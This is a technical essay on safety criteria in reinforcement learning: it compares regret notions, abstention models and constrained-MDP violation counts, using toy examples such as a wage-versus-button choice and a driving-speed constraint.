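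Abstention also has to be informative. In the KWIK model, the learner observes the truth after abstaining, so someone or something must supply it. In the example of the wage and the button, a KWIK learner asked whether pressing is safe would abstain once, observe the answer and make no mistakes. But an agent that abstains by staying at work learns nothing about the button. Yu and Blanchard also study a version where the learner sees the correct answer only if it has made a prediction. Their algorithm has nearly the same guarantees in that version, but it learns from its mistakes, which an agent facing the button can't do.

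In the two-lever example, a learner that must answer makes at most one mistake, which is the best possible bound for two hypotheses. That mistake is pulling the wrong lever. As under Hutter's proposal, the count stays at one no matter how long the agent then goes without reward.

Li and colleagues developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where the input often depends on the agent's own behaviour. In their navigation example, an agent chooses among three routes without knowing the cost of each road. After taking the middle route, it can work out the cost of the bottom route from the roads it has already used. The cost of one road on the top route is still unknown, so the agent provisionally assumes it is zero and tries that route next, which turns out to have the lowest cost. An agent that guessed the missing cost from its data might have stayed on the middle route for ever.

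The rule helps when a bad road adds only a few units to a trip's total. With the button, the same rule makes the agent gamble. The prediction component has no data on the button, so it abstains, and the planning component assumes the highest possible reward, 1 per step. This is more than the wage, so the agent presses at once. If the world is bad, the agent is ruined, even though the prediction component has made no mistakes and has met the KWIK standard. R-Max, one of the algorithms that inspired the framework, explores this way and entered thousands of unsafe states in the island experiment of Roderick and colleagues.

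Even a single unknown probability can require many trials. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the bias of a coin is

$$B(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^{2}}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For an accuracy of 0.05 with 99% confidence, this is about 1,060 abstentions. If each abstention leads the agent to try an action with a 1% chance of ruin, the agent has about a 0.002% chance of surviving them all.

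The planning rule is at fault, not the abstentions. A planner could use the same information to assume the worst about unknown actions, and so keep its wage, or to decide when to ask a teacher. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines KWIK and mistake-bound learners in an agent that both explores on its own and learns from a teacher's demonstrations.

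### Errors of very different kinds

Separate counts prevent many small gains from making up for one disaster. With a single total, an agent that gains 0.01 per step by answering when it should abstain can offset a loss of 1,000 in 100,000 steps. These gains can't offset the loss if mistakes have their own fixed limit.

A plain count gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 mushroom species is poisonous. A learner that calls each species harmless until proved wrong makes one mistake, the best possible score without abstentions, but that mistake poisons someone. A learner that calls each new species poisonous never misses the poisonous one but may raise 999 false alarms. The mistake count strongly favours the first learner.

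The count can also hide how safe a learner is. Sayedi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a class of rules that could describe a food allergy, in which a dish causes a reaction if it contains at least one harmful ingredient. The algorithm sorts ingredients into harmful, harmless and unknown. When the known ingredients don't determine the outcome, it abstains if the dish contains one unknown ingredient and predicts a reaction if it contains two or more. If that reaction doesn't occur, at least two unknown ingredients must be harmless. With 20 ingredients, the algorithm therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times.

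All of these mistakes are false alarms, because the algorithm calls a dish harmless only when it knows that every ingredient is. A plain count would rank ten false alarms as much worse than the single poisoning, even though none of those wrong answers harmed anyone. However, in this model the learner finds out the truth about every dish, including those on which it abstains, and in practice somebody may have to eat a dish to find out. To distinguish the poisoning from the false alarms, a criterion has to weight each error by its chance of catastrophe, as Plaut and colleagues do, or count only violations of a stated safety constraint.

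## Counting safety violations separately from reward

In a constrained MDP (CMDP), every action has a cost as well as a reward. A self-driving car might earn reward for arriving quickly and incur a cost whenever it leaves its lane. In the usual setting, the agent plays K episodes of H steps, starting each episode from the same state, and a policy's expected total cost per episode must not exceed a limit α set by the designer. The comparator is the policy with the highest expected reward among those within the limit.

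Reward regret against the best policy that obeys the safety limit cannot measure safety, because an agent that breaks the limit may earn more than that policy and have negative regret. Theorems for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) therefore bound violations separately. This second bound may still permit a disaster, depending on how violations are counted.

### Four counts

Let C_k be the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in episode k. The two most common counts, both of which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define, are

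$$\text{Net violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-\alpha),\qquad \text{Positive-part violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\ C_k-\alpha\}$$

In the net count, an episode below the limit offsets one above it. The positive-part count adds up only the amounts above the limit. A stricter standard, zero violation, requires C_k to stay within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1−δ. The fourth criterion counts harmful events or unsafe actions instead of expected costs, and requires their number to stay finite however long the agent runs.

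| What happens over 1,000 episodes | Net violation | Positive-part violation | Episodes above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half exceed the limit by 1, half fall short by 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| The first 10 exceed it by 1, the rest match it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The first 10 exceed it by 1, the rest fall short by 0.1 | −89 | 10 | 10 |
| None exceeds it | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

The net count ranks the first run above the second, although the first has fifty times as many violations. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

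### Net violation and the price of cost

Many practical algorithms nevertheless have guarantees only for the net count. These Lagrangian algorithms multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight after an episode whose cost exceeds the limit and lower it after an episode whose cost is below the limit. Efroni and colleagues prove that both reward regret and net violation grow like √K over K episodes with this method. Their result assumes that the agent observes its costs and returns to the start after each episode, but the agent doesn't need a safe policy in advance.

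A one-step example shows how episodes below the limit cancel out violations. Driving fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, driving slowly has neither, and the cost limit is 0.3. While the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, the agent always drives fast and exceeds the limit by 0.7, so the penalty rises. Once the penalty is above 1, the agent always drives slowly and stays 0.3 below the limit, so the penalty falls. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent drives fast in about 300. The net violation is close to zero, but the positive-part violation, which counts only the episodes over the limit, is about 210.

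*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) reports such oscillations in a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run. It did better than the paper's own algorithm on the net count but worse on the positive-part count.

A bound on net violation offers no protection if the first violation ends the run, because the cautious episodes that would have offset it never happen.

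### Positive-part violation

Efroni and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no price. Like UCRL, it plans with the most favourable model consistent with the agent's data. The resulting policy may exceed the true limit, because the agent may have underestimated its cost, but the possible error shrinks as data accumulate. With S states and A actions, reward regret and positive-part violation are both at most of order

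$$H^{2}\sqrt{S^{3}AK}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The agent again needs resets and observed costs, and some policy within the limit must exist. For a problem as small as the one Müller and colleagues simulated, the formula gives 625√K. This is more than the largest possible violation until about 16,000 episodes have passed, even without constants and logarithms.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could achieve bounds without cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a Lagrangian algorithm that achieves the √K rate by updating only the Lagrange multiplier and recomputing the policy each time. The 2024 paper describes that method as computationally inefficient and offers a faster one, which adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and shrinks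 the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update. Both changes damp the oscillation, so in the driving example the agent would settle near a policy that drives fast with probability 0.3.

The faster algorithm has a much weaker bound, of order K^0.93. Ignoring constants, the average violation falls to 0.01 after 10,000 episodes at the √K rate, but only after about 10²⁸ episodes at the K^0.93 rate. Müller and colleagues consider their analysis pessimistic, and in the simulation they chose the algorithm's settings by trial rather than from the theorem.

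A sublinear positive-part bound ensures that large violations become rare. If the total violation is at most 1,000 over a million episodes, at most 10,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. But the bound doesn't prevent a violation in the first episode, when the agent knows least. If that violation ends the run, the agent has no later episodes in which to improve.

### No violation in any episode

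To avoid violations from the start, the agent needs something safe to do while it learns. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that without further assumptions no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety throughout, even in a simple bandit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore give the agent one policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

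1. It estimates rewards, costs and transitions from past episodes. It then raises the cost estimates to allow for uncertainty, and raises the reward estimates to encourage exploration.
2. It plays the safe policy until the data show, even with raised costs, that this policy is comfortably within the limit.
3. From then on, it plays the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose raised cost estimate is within the limit.

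Policies similar to the safe one pass the test in step 3 first, and trying them produces the data needed to approve others. With probability at least 1−δ, no episode exceeds the limit, and reward regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^{3}}{d}\sqrt{S^{3}AK}+\frac{H^{5}S^{3}A}{\min\{d,d^{2}\}}$$

again up to logarithmic factors. With five states, actions and steps, this says something about reward only after about a million episodes if d = 1, and about 100 million if d = 0.1.

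Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the extra regret from starting with a small margin. Let d be the margin of the policy the agent is given, and ρ the largest margin of any policy. Their algorithm uses the given policy to search safely for one with a margin of at least ρ/2, then continues from that policy. Its regret over K episodes is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), omitting other factors, and no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, the formula gives 2,200, whereas a bound of √K/d gives 100,000. The result holds even if an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, as long as costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities.

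Their algorithm builds on one by Stradi and colleagues that keeps the expected cost within the limit by choosing randomly between a safe policy and a new one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.5, and the new policy might cost as much as 3. The agent plays the safe policy with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.2, so the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. The episode therefore counts as having no violation, although one time in five the agent runs a policy that may cost three times the limit.

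In the wage-and-button example, suppose that taking the wage has a safety cost of 0, pressing the button in the bad world has a safety cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Taking the wage is then the known safe policy. The same rule allows the agent to press with probability 0.1 in the first episode, before it has any evidence about the button. A bad press spoils only one episode if the environment resets, and the agent learns from it. Without resets, an agent in the bad world can have a 10% chance of permanent ruin without violating the limit.

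Plaut and colleagues list the strong assumptions that such guarantees need when there is no mentor: a known safe policy, resets and observed costs.

### Two meanings of constant violation

Liu and colleagues prove that total net violation can stay below a constant that does not depend on K if a policy strictly within the limit exists, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. They tighten the limit in episode k by an amount that shrinks like 1/√k. These reductions add up to order √K, enough to offset the √K violation caused by learning errors. The guarantee depends on later episodes making up for earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its first episodes.

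Stradi and colleagues achieve a constant bound on the positive-part count. One learning procedure searches for a policy with little violation, while a second finds the constraint that this policy violates most. The search ends after a number of episodes that does not depend on K, and the agent then uses the resulting policy as its safe policy. Zuo and Stradi give the bound on total violation as order 1/ρ⁴, which, ignoring other factors, is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.1.

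The agent may incur all of this violation during the initial search. A constant bound is still very useful if the agent can survive several small violations, but if the first violation would be fatal, the agent may never finish the search.

### A finite number of failures

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) count unsafe actions directly in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. In their simplest case, a bandit, pulling arm a causes damage with probability μ_a. The agent starts with no safe policy and doesn't know the probabilities, but it observes whether each pull causes damage. It tries arms and permanently discards any that causes damage.

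An unsafe arm with damage probability μ_a lasts 1/μ_a pulls on average before it causes damage, so the expected number of pulls on unsafe arms is at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

Suppose five of ten arms are unsafe, each with a damage probability of 0.1. The agent pulls unsafe arms at most 50 times on average. If it chooses uniformly among the remaining arms, it finds all five within about 140 pulls on average. It suffers damage at most five times, because each unsafe arm can harm it only once.

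The bound grows as damage becomes rarer. An arm with a one-in-a-million chance of damage may take a million pulls to detect, though it still causes only one failure. In MDPs, a related algorithm identifies all unsafe state-action pairs in a finite expected number of steps.

The agent can identify an unsafe arm only by being damaged by it, and Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable. In the two-lever example, one bad pull would reveal the bad lever. A finite bound on failures is useful when the agent can survive them, but if the first failure ends the run, the agent cannot use what it has learned.

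### Rare disasters within the limit

A limit on expected cost permits disasters if they are rare enough. If a disaster costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy with a 1% chance of disaster in each one does not violate the limit, although a disaster within 1,000 episodes is almost certain.

The driving example shows the same weakness. An agent that drives fast throughout 300 of 1,000 episodes has a positive-part violation of 210. If it instead drives fast with probability 0.3 in every episode, the violation is zero, even though it drives fast just as often on average and exposes other road users to the same danger.

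Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem under the zero-violation theorems. To keep the total risk over 1,000 episodes at 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.00001 per episode. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy's margin could be larger than the limit itself. The first term in Zuo and Stradi's bound would then be at least three million. An agent in ten-step episodes can lose at most 10,000 over the whole run, so the bound would be uninformative. A limit of zero leaves no margin. The product criterion of Plaut and colleagues requires the total risk beyond the mentor's own to vanish, but in their setting the agent can ask for help.

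*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) replaces the limit on expected damage with a damage budget Δ that the agent must not exceed, with probability 1. A policy that considers only the current state may be inadequate, because the best plan might be to take a high-reward but damaging action exactly Δ times and then stop. The agent therefore tracks its remaining budget. For each action, it calculates the smallest budget that would be enough in the worst case if it acted as safely as possible afterwards.

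With a budget of zero violations, whether an action is allowed depends on whether it could cause damage, not on how likely the damage is. The agent must avoid an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of damage as strictly as one that always causes it. This rules out even rare disasters, but the agent must know in advance which outcomes are possible, because it cannot learn this safely by trial and error.

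### Two bounds or one large penalty

A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and bound ordinary regret. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) argues for a separate damage signal, because an agent can then identify safe policies independently of the rewards.

A fixed penalty can also fail to produce the best policy within a limit. Efroni and colleagues point out that this policy may have to be random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the driving example, the best policy drives fast with probability 0.3. With a penalty below 1, the agent always drives fast, and with a penalty above 1 it never does. At exactly 1, every mixture earns the same reward after the penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.3 over any other probability.

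A counterargument is that a large enough penalty can express the same preference for safety. If some policy stays within the safety limit by a margin of ρ, the penalty weight that balances reward against violations is at most H/ρ, by a result that Müller and colleagues use. With H = 5 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 50. Any higher weight keeps the optimal policy within the limit, although it may make the agent more cautious than necessary, for example by always driving slowly. A penalty can also match a hard constraint exactly. Castellano and colleagues themselves rewrite the damage budget as a term in the value function that is minus infinity if the agent might exceed the budget and zero otherwise.

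This reply is convincing about which policy is best, but less convincing about what a learning guarantee establishes. A penalty of 1,000 per disaster widens the range of rewards about a thousandfold, and standard regret bounds grow in proportion. Over K = 1,000,000 episodes, a bound of √K grows from 1,000 to about a million, which allows about 1,000 disasters. A separate bound on the number of disasters does not loosen when the designer raises the penalty.

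The penalty needed to deter an agent from pressing the button also depends on the agent's beliefs. With any finite penalty for ruin, an agent that maximises expected reward will press the button once it is confident enough that the world is good.

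## Which criteria reward avoiding disaster

The table applies each criterion to the two examples. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for the good lever or the good world and the second is for the bad one. Losses are totals over T steps, but the catastrophe criterion gives a probability. Here p is the prior probability that lever a is the good one, or that the button's world is good. The advisor and the mentors know which world the agent is in.

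| Criterion | Pulling the good or bad lever | Pressing the button | Refusing the button | Can an agent meet it without help? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | 0, T | 0, T/2 | T/2, 0 | No | Recoverable mistakes |
| Asymptotic optimality | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Yes | The true environment is in the class |
| γ-regret | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | T/2, 0 | Yes | Finitely many states |
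| Policy regret | 0, T | 0, T/2 | T/2, 0 | No | An environment with limited memory |
| Regret within communicating states | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes | A way back to the start from everywhere the agent can go |
| Regret within safely returnable states | Does not apply | Forbidden | 0, 0 | Yes | A safe starting set; similar actions have similar effects |
| Bayesian regret | (1−p)T for lever a, pT for lever b | (1−p)T/2 | pT/2 | It can reach the minimum, which is above zero | A prior |
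| Regret with an advisor | 0, T | 0, T/2 | T/2, 0 | No | An advisor who avoids every trap and sometimes acts optimally |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No | A mentor; similar inputs carry similar dangers |
| Regret against a mentor who takes over | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | No | A mentor |
| Regret against a mentor's separate run | 0, T | 0, T/2 | T/2, 0 | No | A mentor; similar states behave alike |
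| Mistakes and abstentions | 0, 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes if it may make mistakes, otherwise no | The true hypothesis is in the class |
| Safety violations | 0, over the limit | 0, over the limit | 0, 0 | Only with resets | Observed costs; for zero violations, also a known safe policy |

Ordinary regret, policy regret, regret with an advisor and regret against a mentor's separate run all assign a full loss of T/2 both to ruin in the bad world and to refusing the button in the good one. If an agent has no information about the button, its losses in the two worlds add up to T/2, so it cannot keep both small. Each criterion that an unaided agent can meet in this example leaves out one of these two losses.

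### Whether the comparator inherits the agent's past

If the comparator starts from the agent's own history, a trap lowers the reward that both the agent and the comparator can earn. Pulling the wrong lever then adds 1 to γ-regret, compared with T for ordinary regret, even though both comparators play perfectly from where they start.

If an optimality notion has to hold only with probability 1, its guarantee covers only the places the agent went, because the probability is over the histories that the agent itself produces. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "serious weakness" of every such notion. It matters less in an ergodic environment, because every policy can produce the same histories.

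The catastrophe criterion also evaluates the mentor on the inputs the agent meets, but it gives the wrong lever the worst possible score because one fatal step sets the product of survival chances to zero. It does not penalize a bad position, such as the icy mountain road, only if the agent reached it without a fatal step.

### How much loss the criterion tolerates

A criterion rules out a disaster only if the total loss it tolerates is smaller than the loss from that disaster. For regret measured from the start, this gives a limit on the probability of an early trap. Suppose the agent enters a trap on its first step with probability q, and the trap lowers the reward it can expect by Δ on every step. The best policy avoids the trap, and the agent cannot beat that policy on average by anything else it does. So

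$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \ge\ q\,\Delta\,T\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\Delta T}$$

With Δ = 1/2, as for the button in the bad world, and ignoring constants, three common rates of regret give these limits:

| Regret grows like | Limit on q over a million steps | Steps needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | 0.2% | 40,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 6% | 1.6 billion |
| T^(9/10) | 50% | 10²³ |

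Plaut and colleagues prove the second and third rates against a mentor's separate run, for states described by one number and four numbers respectively. Both rates are sublinear, so the upper limit on the chance of permanent ruin eventually goes to zero. But after a million steps, the slower one still allows a 50% chance.

The inequality also requires the comparator to be optimal. Suppose the button has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the agent and otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step, while the mentor always takes the wage. An agent that presses averages 0.9 per step, so its regret against the mentor is −0.4T, and a regret bound does not limit its risk. Its regret against the best policy is zero because that policy would press too, so a bound on regret from the start limits only the risks that the comparator would decline.

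Weak asymptotic optimality allows serious errors as long as their number grows more slowly than the number of steps n. Lattimore and Hutter note that one could instead require fewer than log n serious errors. For a million steps that limit is about 14, so neither version gives much protection to an agent that cannot survive one serious error.

### What regret from the start still misses

A trap that the agent enters with k steps left loses only Δk. The bound therefore limits the probability of the trap multiplied by the share of the run that remains:

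$$q\cdot\frac{k}{T}\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\Delta T}$$

If regret is T^(3/4) over a million steps, the right side is again 6%, and the agent could ruin itself with certainty at any point in the last 63,000 steps without exceeding that regret. If regret is T^(9/10), it could do so at any point in the second half. For example, a warehouse robot with a planned life of a million steps could burn the building down at step 950,000. If this halves the reward available afterwards, the robot loses 25,000 units, which is within a regret of 31,600. The owner presumably still needs the warehouse after step one million, but regret over T steps doesn't count losses after step T.

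Regret from the start also undercounts harm that leaves later reward intact. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can lose at most one unit of reward in a single step. If a delivery vehicle injures a pedestrian and drives on to earn full reward, the injury adds at most 1 to its regret. A regret of 31,600 would allow 31,600 such injuries.

One remedy is to let the loss from a single action be as large as the harm it causes. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, put no lower limit on rewards. A single action can then have infinite expected regret, which rules out trying every action, as ordinary bandit algorithms do. Their algorithm, which abstains on unfamiliar inputs, still achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. However, someone has to decide how large a negative reward to assign to a harm such as an injury.

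The catastrophe criterion handles both cases because it counts a fatal step at full weight whenever it occurs. For inputs described by one number, the later algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps the extra risk over a million steps, including the last, to about 3%, ignoring constants. The paper's reward bound for this algorithm implies only the 6% limit on a trap at the start and allows certain ruin near the end. The catastrophe bound is therefore the better measure of the algorithm's safety, although the reward bound is the paper's main result.

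The comparison of learning models includes sublinear and subconstant regret on a shared sequence of states, but only sublinear regret on separate runs. None of the models requires subconstant regret on separate runs, under which both a fatal step at any time and the turn onto the icy road would count against the agent.

### Whether the criterion charges for caution

In the button example, a single number describes how a criterion trades ruin against a missed opportunity. Let w be the charge for pressing in the bad world divided by the charge for refusing in the good one. An agent that minimises its expected charge presses when

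$$p\ >\ \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Ordinary regret penalizes ruin and refusal equally, so w = 1 and the agent presses when p is above 1/2. Under γ-regret, ruin adds a penalty of 1/2 and refusal adds T/2, so w = 1/T. Over a million steps, the agent should press even if the chance of a good world is only one in a million. For a designer who thinks ruin is 99 times as bad as a missed opportunity, w = 99 and the agent should press only when p is above 0.99. The catastrophe criterion does not penalize refusal, so w is infinite and the agent never presses.

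If a criterion doesn't penalize caution, an agent that knows a harmless action can meet it by repeating that action forever. Researchers who use such criteria therefore add another requirement. Plaut and colleagues limit how often the agent may ask for help, and later proved their reward bound. Roderick and colleagues require the agent to get nearly as much reward as the best policy inside the safe region, so it has to explore that region without leaving it.

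When regret is measured against a mentor, the regret an agent incurs for being cautious depends on whether the mentor would have taken the risk. Two teams could use the same algorithm and the same definition of regret, yet disagree about whether their agents were too cautious because they had different mentors.

Constrained MDPs don't need a value for w. Refusing in the good world adds to the agent's reward regret, and pressing in the bad world adds to its violations. These two numbers stay separate until somebody has to choose between agents.

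### What outside knowledge the agent needs

Before the first pull, the agent cannot tell the two lever worlds apart. It can reliably choose correctly in both only if it receives information that differs between them, such as the answer of an informed mentor, who points to lever a in one world and lever b in the other. One such answer is enough in either example.

A prior is the same in both worlds, so it leads the agent to pull the same lever in both. This is why regret with a sane advisor can go to zero, while Bayesian regret without one stays at min(p, 1−p)/2 for the button. A safe starting set that contains only the wage is also the same in both worlds, so the agent refuses in both.

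Assumptions about similarity don't distinguish the two worlds either. They help when the agent faces many situations, because they let it reuse one answer in several of them, but the agent still needs a source for the first answer.

An agent could also learn from records of other runs. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and co-authors that uses sampled trajectories to learn which steps are irreversible. If one state appears before another but never after it, the method classifies the step between them as irreversible. This could warn an agent that a button's effect is permanent, but the method has no regret guarantee, and somebody must already have passed through those states. The warning also wouldn't show whether the effect is good.

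### Leike's comparison of 2016

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contains an earlier table of optimality notions for general environments, with the main difficulty of each. The table includes Bayes optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence, which are equivalent. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's average performance over all computable environments, weighted by a prior.

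| Notion | Leike's comment in 2016 | What later work adds |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy for the true environment | The agent must know the environment in advance | Nothing; it remains the usual comparator |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy satisfies it | Nothing |
| Bayes optimality and its two equivalents | They depend heavily on the prior | Kosoy's regret bound for worlds with traps, given a sane advisor |
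| PAC (a limit on the number of bad steps) | A strong form of asymptotic optimality | A version by Roderick and colleagues that forbids unsafe actions |
| Asymptotic optimality | Thompson sampling and BayesExp achieve it; AIXI does not | Inq achieves the strong version; Cohen and colleagues prove that it leads to destruction or incapacitation |
| Sublinear regret | Impossible in general, possible in recoverable environments | Possible with traps if the agent has suitable help |

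Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality was the only notion of optimality that was objective (independent of a prior) and neither trivial nor impossible. He already knew its main drawback was that the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a wording he credits to Toby Ord.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem weakens the case for asymptotic optimality without contradicting Leike. The criterion is still objective and attainable, but they show that an agent has little to gain by attaining it in a dangerous world. Their result is also more general than Ord's dilemma because it covers every kind of event, not only traps.

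The bottom row has changed most. Sublinear regret is still impossible for an unaided agent with two levers, so Leike's comment still holds for the problem he studied. In the later results, the agent has an advisor or a mentor, which his table did not cover. These results also concern Markov decision processes, a much narrower class than his general environments. For general environments with traps, guarantees measured against a mentor who takes over are still the main alternative to asymptotic optimality.

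### What researchers still disagree about

Leike ends the chapter by asking what a good optimality criterion for general reinforcement learning would be, and researchers have given incompatible answers. Some keep the weaker, own-history comparator. They can argue that an unaided agent can meet this standard and that it requires no prior. Bowling and Elelimy add that, without resets, nobody can estimate what the agent would have earned on a different path. Plaut and colleagues group such criteria with resets and communicating MDPs, as ways of treating all errors as recoverable. They consider this approach unsuitable where a robotic vehicle might crash, since good driving afterwards does not make up for the crash. The two sides disagree partly because they have different purposes. Own-history comparison is a reasonable test of whether an agent adapts, but a poor basis for deciding whether to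 deploy it.

Kosoy prefers to rely on a prior, arguing that no method avoids prior knowledge. Leike's thesis explains why a prior matters more for acting than for predicting. The universal prior depends on the choice of reference computer, but for predicting a computable sequence, a different choice changes the number of errors by at most a constant. No such theorem holds for AIXI. The thesis shows that a prior that makes every change of routine look ruinous can leave AIXI predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half right. If the class contains only ergodic MDPs and the horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal, so the prior's lasting influence comes from the possibility of traps.

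*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment that gives evidence for both sides of this dispute. The agents play a bandit in which one high-reward arm may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to whether the world is safe or risky, but uses ordinary probabilities within each case. Under a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agents treated the world as mostly safe and kept pulling the trap arm. They had much larger regret than the infra-Bayesian agent and a high rate of catastrophe, and Thompson sampling helped only slightly. In a fairly safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than the others. The bandit has no states and the agents could pull the trap arm repeatedly, so the experiment tests the effect of a wrong prior, not of permanent harm.

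A mentor is useful because it supplies information that a prior can't. Plaut and colleagues also point out that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a feasible way to update it, whereas their agent only has to compare inputs. They acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest that an agent could then learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model does not include this kind of learning, which would work only where small harms give warning of large ones. It would not help with the button, which gives no such warning.

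Other researchers would report a second measure alongside regret, whichever comparator is used. The infra-Bayesian paper reports catastrophe rates as well as regret, and the theory of constrained MDPs bounds violations separately. Plaut and colleagues keep regret separate from requests for help because they see no clear way to choose the parameter that would combine them. But separate measures don't rank two agents when one earns more reward and the other is safer. Someone still has to choose w, but can do so after seeing both numbers.

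These positions are easier to combine than they seem from the arguments. Kosoy's algorithm uses a prior and an advisor. Golden Handcuffs uses a prior, several mentors and a comparison with the agent's own history, and it has a separate safety theorem. The disagreement is hardest to resolve when nobody knows more than the agent. An agent facing the button must then risk ruin or give up the reward, and the criteria differ on which counts as failure. Cohen and colleagues think the field should decide what it is trying to achieve before running more experiments, which they fear would otherwise be "deeply aimless".
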